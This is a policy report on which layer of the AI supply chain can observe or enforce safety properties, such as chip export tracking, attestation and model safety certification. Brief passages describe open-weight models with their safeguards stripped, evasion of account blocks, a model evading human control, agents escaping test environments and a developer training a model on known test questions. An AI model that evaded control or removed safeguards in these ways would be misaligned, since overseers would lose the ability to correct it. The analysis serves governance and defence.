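# Which layer of the AI supply chain can enforce which safety property

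## The layers, the firms and what it means to enforce a property

An AI product is rarely the work of one company. The firm that sells an AI assistant usually builds it on a language model that a different firm trained, and the model runs on rented computers full of chips that neither firm designed. This arrangement is called the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a network of organisations and identifies about 9,700 of them through a search of more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026.

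Governments, companies and researchers make many safety demands of the AI supply chain, such as keeping advanced chips out of certain countries or making sure a children's chatbot keeps its conversations suitable for children. A firm can meet such a demand only if it has the necessary data and controls, which are spread across the supply chain.

This report simplifies the AI supply chain into four layers: chip, cloud, model and application. Each layer is a stage with its own controls. Nvidia and AMD design chips, and TSMC manufactures them. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral train models. A much more varied group builds applications.

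A single firm can operate in more than one layer. OpenAI trains models and runs a chatbot, and some cloud providers train models too. Activity in the lower layers is also concentrated in a few firms. Cen and colleagues calculate that, among the 740 companies with chip or computing relationships in their data, activity was as concentrated as if about 18 companies had shared it equally. They counted relationships in public documents, and they expect that measuring by revenue would show even more concentration.

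### One request, four layers

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm that uses another firm's language model to build a healthcare app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. Suppose a doctor asks such an app what dose of a patient's heart medicine would be dangerous.

The application firm knows most about what the question means. It knows that the person asking logged in as a doctor, it has the transcript of the visit, and it decides what happens to the answer. It also has many controls. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a page of advice to firms that build on its models, recommends log-ins, limits on input length and human review of answers before anyone acts on them. Before sending the question, the application firm adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's words. It then sends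 everything through an API (application programming interface), which lets one firm's software send requests to another's and get results back.

The model developer receives the text and the application firm's account details. It does not learn that a doctor is asking unless the text mentions it. The application firm can attach a "safety identifier", a scrambled code that represents one user without naming them, but OpenAI recommends this rather than requiring it. The developer can check the request with a classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as acceptable or not, and can refuse to answer.

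It also controls the model itself through the weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour. Some of that control may pass to firms further down the chain. In the example of Hopkins and colleagues, the app's maker fine-tunes the model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, here from two hospitals, to suit it to a task.

The text also passes through the cloud provider's machines, but the provider's own records measure how those machines are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the type and number of chips, the hours of use, the power draw and the network traffic, most of which providers already collect for billing and fraud detection. The doctor's question barely changes these figures. Some cloud providers also host other firms' models and answer requests themselves, in which case the text goes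 to them rather than to the model's developer.

At the chip layer, enforcement depends on measuring the computation itself. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, as Ansari notes, but its designers meant them for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. An outside instrument can do better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces of the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran seventeen language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. The traces let them distinguish training, inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models. These categories don't distinguish a medical question from a request for a poem. After the sale, such readings ordinarily go to whoever operates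 the machine, not to the chip maker.

The application firm, in turn, understands the question best but usually doesn't know which chip processed it or what country that chip was in.

### Observing and enforcing

A safety property is a statement about an AI system or its use that someone wants to keep true, such as "this chip is not in a barred country". A firm can observe the property if it holds data that shows, with tolerable error, whether the statement is true. How much error is tolerable depends on the consequences of a mistake. If the 97% accuracy reported by Gargiulo and Kulp held in a data centre that ran 10,000 jobs a day, about 300 jobs a day would be mislabelled. That might be acceptable for a survey, but it would be too many errors for an automatic shutdown.

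A firm can enforce the property if it can prevent, stop or reverse a breach. Forbidding the breach in a contract is not enough.

A firm often has one of these two abilities without the other. When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone may download the weights, run them and alter them. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face lists thousands of "uncensored" variants of advanced models, from which someone has deliberately removed the safeguards. The original developer can see the breach from that list but cannot undo it, because it doesn't control the copies on other people's computers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) states that once released, such models "cannot be contained".

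Microsoft (2025) announced in May that a review had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service, but conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other firms' clouds. That August *The Guardian* reported claims that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft opened a second review, which examined its own business records but not the customer's files. The records, including figures for storage in the Netherlands and for the use of AI services, supported parts of the newspaper's account. The company then switched off a set of services to one unit of the ministry. Smith (2025), the company's president, credited the newspaper's sources with "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments"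 in a message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

Microsoft could therefore stop the use, and did so after outsiders told it where to look. It had not detected the use itself, more because of a promise to customers than because of any technical barrier. Such promises will matter again wherever a cloud provider sits between a user and a model. Microsoft's terms had prohibited mass surveillance all along, but that did not lead it to discover the use.

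### Four questions for every case

Each case below ends with short answers to the same four questions about the layers involved:

1. What can the firm at this layer see?
2. What can it do?
3. How easily can someone bypass it?
4. Who else must cooperate?

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sees the text of each request to its GPT-5 model and sorts requests by risk, currently looking for suspicious biology and chemistry. It can hold back an answer while it runs further checks, or permanently block a single safety identifier. If an application firm's traffic keeps reaching high risk levels, OpenAI can cut off the whole firm's access, usually after seven days.

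A blocked user can get around the block by opening a new account in the same app, which gives them a new identifier. OpenAI therefore tells application firms that its blocks work only if the firms stop blocked users from signing up again. If a firm sends no identifiers, OpenAI cannot single out the offender and can only refuse particular requests or penalize every user of the app. Although the model developer can see a good deal of what happens, it can do little to stop a determined individual without the application firm's help.

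### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) examines why a firm sees so little of the chain. They call the limit the accountability horizon, the point beyond which an actor cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those partners deal with, but beyond that it may know nothing.

Cen and colleagues' data include a chain of this length, in which ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accessed OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI's direct partner was Microsoft. If ByteDance had in turn sold a service to another company, that customer would have been three steps from OpenAI.

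Hopkins and colleagues formalize the idea by representing the supply chain as a graph in which each model or dataset is a point and an arrow runs from each component to whatever someone builds from it. The maker of a component knows its ancestors only up to *m* arrows back. Anything that happens between more distant ancestors is a "hidden interaction", which the maker cannot foresee or monitor.

They likewise define control as dispersed when someone upstream can make a change that a firm cannot reverse by adjusting its own component. An application firm may suddenly be in this position when its supplier updates the underlying model.

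Cobbe and colleagues argue that the horizon undermines risk assessment, a favourite tool of regulators. To assess a risk properly, someone must know both how a system was made and what people are using it for. The model developer knows the first, the application firm knows the second, and often nobody knows both. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds reasons why this gap does not close by itself. Firms keep what they know confidential, or do not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks arise only when two firms' technologies are combined, and nobody can see them until a customer switches the product on. The last case, on the EU AI Act, discusses how the law should divide duties among such firms.

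Cobbe and colleagues suggest ways to push the horizon back, such as requiring providers to establish who their customers are and what they intend, or monitoring services for misuse. They say these measures let a provider see one or two steps along the supply chain. A firm that owns several layers can see further to begin with.

Their pessimism about risk assessment holds best for harms that depend on production and use together. Some properties do not depend on both. For example, a firm could in principle determine whether a chip is in a barred country without seeing any other layer, because the chip's location has nothing to do with the system prompt of the app it serves. A rule for identifying such properties would help.

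### The end-to-end argument

One candidate principle for assigning jobs to layers comes from computer networking. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) asks which jobs a network should do and which it should leave to the programs at either end. It argues that some functions can be complete and correct "only with the knowledge and help of the application", so the network alone cannot fully provide them, however well it is built.

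Their main example is moving a file from one computer to another. The first computer reads the file from its disk, the network carries it across in pieces, and the second computer writes it to its own disk. A faulty disk, a copying error in the software, a piece lost on the network or a crash halfway through can damage the file. One remedy is to reinforce every stage separately. Another, which takes less work, is to use a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. After the transfer, the receiving program reads the file back from disk, recomputes the number and tries again if it differs from the original. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these dangers, so the program would still need the checksum.

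Saltzer and colleagues describe a case at MIT where programmers forgot this. The network checked data on every hop between gateways, the machines that join one local network to another, so programmers assumed that transmission was safe. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted the source files of an operating system. The owners had to repair them by hand from old printouts.

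Lower layers still have a role under this argument. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 500 messages will arrive whole on fewer than one attempt in a hundred, so a modest effort to reduce losses inside the network avoids many retries. Saltzer and colleagues call their principle a guideline and "not an absolute rule", and applying it well depends largely on identifying where the ends are.

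Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a version of this idea to AI in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The doctor's question supports their point, since the same words are routine from a cardiologist and alarming from someone who wishes the patient ill, and the model developer receives only the words. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that the claim is too sweeping, because some interventions make sense in the model and others in the product around it, and deciding which takes case-by-case judgement.

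The reply seems right, and a distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) helps show why. Safety engineers traditionally judge a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on a given kind of road. Researchers working on the most advanced models look instead at dangers that reach beyond any one application, such as instructions for making a bomb or a model's ability to evade human control. A model developer can recognise bomb instructions without knowing much about the app.

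The analogy with file transfer is imperfect because both ends of a file transfer want the file to arrive intact, whereas the user of an AI product, or the firm that built it, may want the breach. Saltzer and colleagues touched on this problem when they discussed encryption. They wrote that an application should encrypt its own messages, but that the network may also need to encrypt all traffic in case a misbehaving user or program sends out something that should stay secret. The two measures meet different needs, and neither replaces the other. Rickard recounts in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* that Clark returned to the problem in 2000, by which time spammers and others had made it clear that not everyone at the ends meant well.

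Applied to AI, the argument suggests that a firm can fully enforce a safety property only at a layer where it knows what would count as a breach. Below that layer, other firms can make breaches rarer or more expensive, and can serve as a backstop when the application firm is itself at fault. The cases test this hypothesis. A chip maker or cloud provider that reliably enforced a property whose meaning depended on the user's situation would be evidence against it. A well-informed firm that failed to act would not, because the hypothesis is that knowledge is necessary for full enforcement, not that it is sufficient.

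### The nine properties

The cases begin with the chip and move up through the cloud and the model to the application, before turning to a test environment and to the law. One property belongs to each:

1. An advanced chip stays out of the countries that may not have it.
2. A chip runs the software that its operator has declared.
3. A customer who may not buy advanced chips cannot rent the same computing power instead.
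4. A model does not help its users to carry out cyberattacks.
5. Someone notices when a customer misuses a model through another firm's cloud.
6. A product for children keeps its answers suitable for children.
7. An image generator does not make abusive pictures of real people.
8. AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, stay inside the environment in which their developer is testing them.
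9. Each legal duty falls on a firm with the knowledge and the access to carry it out.

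## Checking where AI chips are: the Chip Security Act

The first property is keeping advanced chips out of countries that aren't allowed to have them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these rules, can refuse a licence before a sale, but it has had no reliable way to find out where a chip goes afterwards. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to add to the annual defence bill, would require one.

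### How sellers lose sight of a chip

A chip designer such as Nvidia often doesn't sell to the firm that will use the chip. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained the problem to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. A server manufacturer may buy the chip and sell it to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller, which sells it to the user. Each sale is an opportunity to divert the chip. Factories outside the United States also make most of the chips that American firms sell abroad, so US law enforcement has little chance to intercept them.

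This is the accountability horizon in a physical supply chain. Nvidia knows the server manufacturer, but the reseller's customer is several contracts away. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the buyers are often shell companies in countries that export controls don't cover. The article cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for the illicit-trade research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace other routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

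Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips taken into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. US indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. To estimate the total, researchers have to guess what share of the trade has gone undetected, and the result depends heavily on that guess. The total is twice the known number if half the trade is undetected, and ten times the known number if 90% is.

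Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that BIS require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner, and that distributors check their buyers more carefully. Such records depend on the honesty of each seller in the chain. CNAS also recommended location verification, which is any method of establishing where a chip is after its sale.

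### Timing a reply from the chip

The method that most proposals favour is ping-based location verification. A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how long the reply takes. The method needs a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, and a chip with a secret key that nobody can copy. It has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
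2. The chip signs the challenge, which means that it uses its secret key to compute a reply that no other chip could produce. It sends this back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If *t* is the round-trip time and *c* the speed of light, the signal has travelled at most *ct*. That includes the trip to the chip and back, so the distance *d* to the chip satisfies *d* ≤ *ct*/2. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore raises the maximum possible distance by about 150 km.

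Light needs just over 25 milliseconds to travel from a landmark in Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, and back. A chip that returns a valid signature to the landmark in under 25 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shanghai. Ruling out all of China requires a stricter limit of about 13 milliseconds, because the island of Hainan, in the far south, is only about 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip in a well-connected Singapore data centre can meet this limit.

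A smuggler in Shanghai could make a chip seem up to 7,500 km farther from the server by delaying its reply by 50 milliseconds. Making it seem nearer would require an earlier reply, but the chip cannot sign a random number before receiving it. Relaying the messages through an accomplice's computer in Singapore would not help, because the challenge would still have to travel to Shanghai and back. The smuggler could deceive the server by extracting the chip's secret key, which would let the computer in Singapore answer for the chip.

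The satellite positioning used in phones lacks this protection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that GPS is usually accurate to about 3 to 100 metres, but that equipment costing as little as $200 can fake the signal. Methods based on delay are accurate only to between 10 and 1,000 km, but they are more secure, which makes them better for telling whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai.

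Real messages travel more slowly than light in a vacuum. Light in glass fibre covers roughly 200 km in a millisecond, cables take detours, and traffic waits at junctions. A verifier could allow for these delays to get a tighter estimate of the chip's position. IAPS warns that a smuggler could exploit this with dark fibre, a private cable free of congestion, because replies would arrive faster than the verifier expected. The bound *ct*/2 avoids this weakness, but it is useful only if a landmark is reasonably close to every honestly located chip.

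A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is not in a barred country, at least at that moment. A slow reply shows much less, because the chip may be in Shanghai or on a busy network in Singapore. A missing reply may mean that someone has smuggled the chip, switched it off, broken it or put it behind a firewall. Since a smuggler can block a chip's replies, a regulator who waited for a signal from inside China would probably catch few people. The system works only if owners have to account for chips that stop replying.

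### CSET's comparison of the methods

Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared the alternatives in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. They considered five families of methods:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the data centre;
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends in chips for examination;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools, which keep track of a firm's equipment;
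- geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based verification.

Of the methods assessed, only physical inspections and ping-based verification were judged verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings under any combination of assumptions they tried, which strongly supports the ranking. The simulations are weaker evidence for the value of either method, because the real number of diverted chips is unknown and the amount of smuggling that a check would deter is, in Feldgoise's word, "unknowable".

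CSET concludes that location verification would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a price it calls "feasible but non-trivial". It also says the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. One is precision, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, but not which of two data centres in the same city holds it.

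CSET's researchers recommend combining the methods, with pings to flag suspicious chips and inspectors to follow up. They would also make a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, responsible for keeping a record of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Without that record, pings could show that a chip was not in China but not that it had left its approved data centre in Malaysia, which may be the first sign of a diversion.

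### What the bill requires

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The committee's version gives the Commerce Secretary one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern".

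The definition of a mechanism is broad and includes periodic audits at the approved site and ping-based verification. In June, Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, offered a revised version of it as an amendment to the defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) lists two further options: periodic statements from a reliable firm that all its chips are accounted for, and any other method that the Secretary finds convincing. The Secretary may choose different mechanisms for different regions and firms.

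Successive versions of the bill have given the Commerce Department more time and discretion. The table draws on Huizenga's text and on *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, in which the blogger Rehman (2026) compares the two earlier versions.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms required | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
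| Rule on reporting diverted or unverified chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year, but reporting is optional |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms after the study | Mandatory | At the Secretary's discretion, within two more years | At the Secretary's discretion, within two more years |

The June version also sets intermediate deadlines of 210 days for a report to Congress and 270 days for draft rules. It lets the Secretary waive the requirements after finding, among other things, that they place an undue burden on US competitiveness.

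On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bill in the defence package. Faisal reports that leaders of both chambers had already agreed and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act is likely to become law. The final wording of the package had not been published as of 4 December and may differ from both 2026 versions.

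Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes two criticisms that the text supports. First, inspections are only one option, and "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can move or replace equipment before the inspector arrives. Smugglers have apparently prepared for inspections already. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a prosecution in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and removed labels with hair dryers to attach them elsewhere.

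Rehman's second criticism is that the bill would take effect too slowly. If it passes in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and stronger ones could take until about the end of 2030. These dates are upper limits, and the Commerce Department could move faster.

### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry has mainly objected that the checks may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association and other industry groups had also asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

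Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The account therefore comes only from Foster, who has an interest in the bill.

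Nvidia's conduct is better evidence. On 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are newer cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips. It uses server-reported data and communication delays to assess whether the chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

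Fleet Intelligence shows that a chip designer can collect location data on a large scale from customers who cooperate. Catching those who don't is harder, because smugglers have good reason not to install the tool. The estimated number of chips smuggled into China in two years is more than four times the number the tool covers. Nvidia does have some leverage over firms that want a continuing relationship with it. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

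Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it earns money from the sales that its software might call into question. CSET therefore recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and collect the reports.

Cost is a weaker objection. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee version would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Neither figure includes all the costs to chip firms and their customers, but $12 million is about 4% of the value of the chips in the Russian case alone.

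The bill's effects on security and trust are harder to quantify. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* argues that tracking would create a new target for attackers, and that including the bill in the defence package has limited debate about it. According to Transformer, Nvidia worries that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to Washington. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that ping software would reveal only a chip's approximate region and nothing about the models or data on it. It adds that chip operators already record more revealing information, such as power consumption and temperature. This addresses the worry about surveillance better than the one about hacking, since any additional software that communicates with the outside can contain flaws.

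### Detecting a diverted chip and disabling it

A location check can detect a diverted chip without being able to stop it from working. IAPS describes measures that would also restrict the chip's use. A chip with region locking would shut down if it could not verify its location. A milder version would slow the connections between chips until the owner had explained the problem. Under either measure, a smuggler who blocked the location check would be left with chips that were slowed or shut down. But a network fault or an attack on the landmark servers could also disrupt a lawful data centre.

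Huizenga's text covers detection but does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (which makes a device work only inside a set area) or any physical change to the hardware. Under the June version, the Commerce Department may require firms to tell BIS when they cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. BIS could then investigate, seek an inspection abroad and pursue penalties under export law, but the chip would keep working in the meantime.

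BIS may struggle to investigate every missed check. If 1% of the chips that Fleet Intelligence covers missed a check in one week, BIS would have 1,000 cases, most of them probably innocent. As of July 2026, the agency had a relatively small budget and outdated technology, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). CSET's advice to centralise the records would help, because investigators could look for resellers that sold many of the chips that missed checks, instead of pursuing each chip separately.

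A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would return the same result either way. This is a better reason to add a second control, on remote rental (discussed in the third case), than to reject location tracking, as the article does. Knowing what software a chip runs would take a different kind of signed report, discussed in the next case.

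### Answers for the chip layer

1. **What can the firm see?** With a landmark nearby, a chip designer can confirm that a chip that answers is outside a barred country. It cannot locate a silent chip.
2. **What can it do?** It can refuse partner status or further sales to a suspicious customer. Under the bill it need not be able to disable a chip it has already sold.
3. **How easily can someone bypass it?** Cutting a chip off from the landmark is easy but leaves a gap in the records. Faking a nearby reply requires the chip's secret key.
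4. **Who else must cooperate?** Cloud providers must let their chips answer, resellers must disclose their buyers, and BIS must follow up the alerts, often on foreign soil.

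## Checking what a chip runs: hardware attestation

The second property is that a chip runs only the work its owner has declared. A location check may show that a chip is in an approved data centre in Singapore, but not whether it is serving a chatbot, training a new model or forecasting the weather. A check on the work itself would be particularly useful to rival states. If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would let foreign inspectors read its code.

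*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a design that would build the means of proof into the hardware by giving each AI chip a second processor to check its work. FlexHEG has no working prototype, but it extends attestation, a feature that Nvidia already sells. In attestation, the hardware produces a signed report that states which chip it is and what software it has loaded.

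### How a chip proves what it has loaded

Attestation relies on hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, like the checksum in the file-transfer example, except that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. On Nvidia's recent data-centre chips the process has five steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a secret key into the chip. The key is unique to that chip, and a public certificate lets others check its signatures.
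2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that Nvidia signed the firmware, the chip's built-in software, and refuses to run anything else.
3. The chip computes hashes of its firmware and of selected settings, and stores them where later software cannot overwrite them.
4. A verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report that contains this number and the hashes, so its owner cannot pass off an old report as new.
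5. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked the chip's certificate and compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the fused key as the root of a "chain of trust", in which each layer of software authenticates the next. The verifier can be Nvidia's online service or another firm's, such as Intel's, which can check up to eight Nvidia chips in a single request. Either way, the verifier has to rely on Nvidia's keys and reference values.

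The chip's report covers only the lowest layers of software. The entries in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include the driver and firmware versions, whether the hashes match the reference values, and whether the random number is correct. They do not identify the model the chip is running.

For that, the verifier also needs a report from a trusted execution environment on the computer's central processor. The hardware isolates this part of the computer from everything else on the machine, including the operator's software, and it can attest to the code inside it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". Intel and AMD build such environments into their central processors, and Nvidia has extended them to its AI chips, starting with the H100. The industry calls this kind of protected processing confidential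 computing.

Nvidia developed the feature for customers who want to keep their data secret from the cloud provider whose machines they rent. These customers have no reason to undermine the proof it provides. A regulator would ask the chip's owner for proof, and the owner may have something to hide and can leave the feature switched off. A valid report shows that one chip loaded certain software at one time, but not what the owner's other chips were doing.

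The number of chips that can share one protected environment used to be a serious limit, but confidential computing now supports work spread over several AI chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur described such modes in August 2025, and Nvidia's release notes cover a configuration with eight chips. Ansari's April 2026 statement that confidential computing did not yet support this was therefore already out of date. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system, which the company says is in full production, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that this covers 72 AI chips, 36 central processors and the links between them.

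The largest training runs need many such racks. In June, speakers at CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, said it was still a challenge to attest dozens of chips and switches as a single trusted system.

### Proving that a model passed its safety test

Suppose a regulator requires a model to pass a safety test before public release. The developer will not share the weights, and the auditor will not share the test questions because the developer could train the model to do well on those questions alone. Users also want to know that they are talking to the model that passed and not to a cheaper substitute.

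Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that addresses all three concerns. Let *M* be the model's weights, *C* the code that runs the test, *D* the test questions and *R* the result, and let H(*M*) be the hash of *M*. The system works as follows:

1. A trusted execution environment starts up and attests that it has loaded software that both sides have inspected. The developer then encrypts *M*, and the auditor encrypts *C* and *D*, so that only this environment can read them.
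2. The environment runs the test and obtains *R*.
3. It signs a certificate that links H(*M*) and the hash of *C* and *D* to *R*, and publishes it in a public log.
4. When the developer later loads a model to serve users, a second environment computes the model's hash. If this differs from H(*M*), the environment refuses to run the model.
5. Each user receives, along with the answer, a signed statement that links H(*M*), the question, the answer and *R*.

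If the hardware is sound, the user can conclude that the weights that produced this answer scored *R* on that test. The second environment will not serve other weights, so this setup enforces the use of the tested weights as well as letting the user check it.

A matching hash shows only that two files are the same, not whether the model's answers are harmful. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, whether the change removes the model's safeguards or has no noticeable effect. In one of the prototype's tests, the model gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts (2.4%). A user who received one of those answers would also receive a valid certificate, and someone would still have to decide whether a 2.4% failure rate was acceptable for that user.

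The certificate is also only as informative as the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so many important properties may be hard to verify even with perfect hardware.

Developers often make a model cheaper to run by storing each weight with fewer digits. This compression changes the model's hash. The prototype can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but the two may behave differently. In a test of general knowledge, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the original 58.9%, although the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. A regulator would therefore do better to test the version that users will get.

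The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on central processors, which was slow. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that AI chips with confidential computing could reduce this to about five times the normal cost.

The UK's AI Security Institute piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

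### What flexHEG would add

In the flexHEG design, a "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that pass between them. A sealed enclosure protects both processors. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys. The maker could also have this mechanism permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. In future hardware, the guarantee processor could be a separate small chip or part of a larger one, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Petrie and colleagues suggest that early versions could instead adapt the network card that connects a server to others.

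They describe four main categories of guarantee:

| Category | What the hardware does | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Provides signed evidence about its work | The owner, or an authority that demands evidence | Proof that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train |
| Rules | Blocks work that breaks a set rule | Whoever can update the rules, from the owner to a group of states | No training run above 10²⁵ operations |
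| Binding commitments | Applies a rule that the owner cannot withdraw for a fixed period | The owner | Two rivals accept the same limit for a year |
| Discretionary enforcement | Blocks work that an authority has not approved | The authority | A licence for large training runs that expires unless renewed |

Verification lets others observe a breach, while the remaining categories can prevent one. The licence in the last row has to expire because an owner could block a shutdown command, much as a smuggler can block a location check. If the owner blocks a licence renewal, the licence expires and the chip shuts down.

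Verification works through "receipts", signed records of what data a chip processed and how. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to training a model, and the limit is 10²⁵. The guarantee processors can add up the receipts and issue a new one stating only that the total is below the limit. A foreign government would learn that the developer had kept to the limit, but not the exact total or how the model was trained.

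A developer might get around such a limit by splitting a large system into several models, training each one separately and combining them where the hardware can't detect it. Petrie and colleagues expect this to make the system perform worse, so a lower limit could compensate.

### Workload certificates

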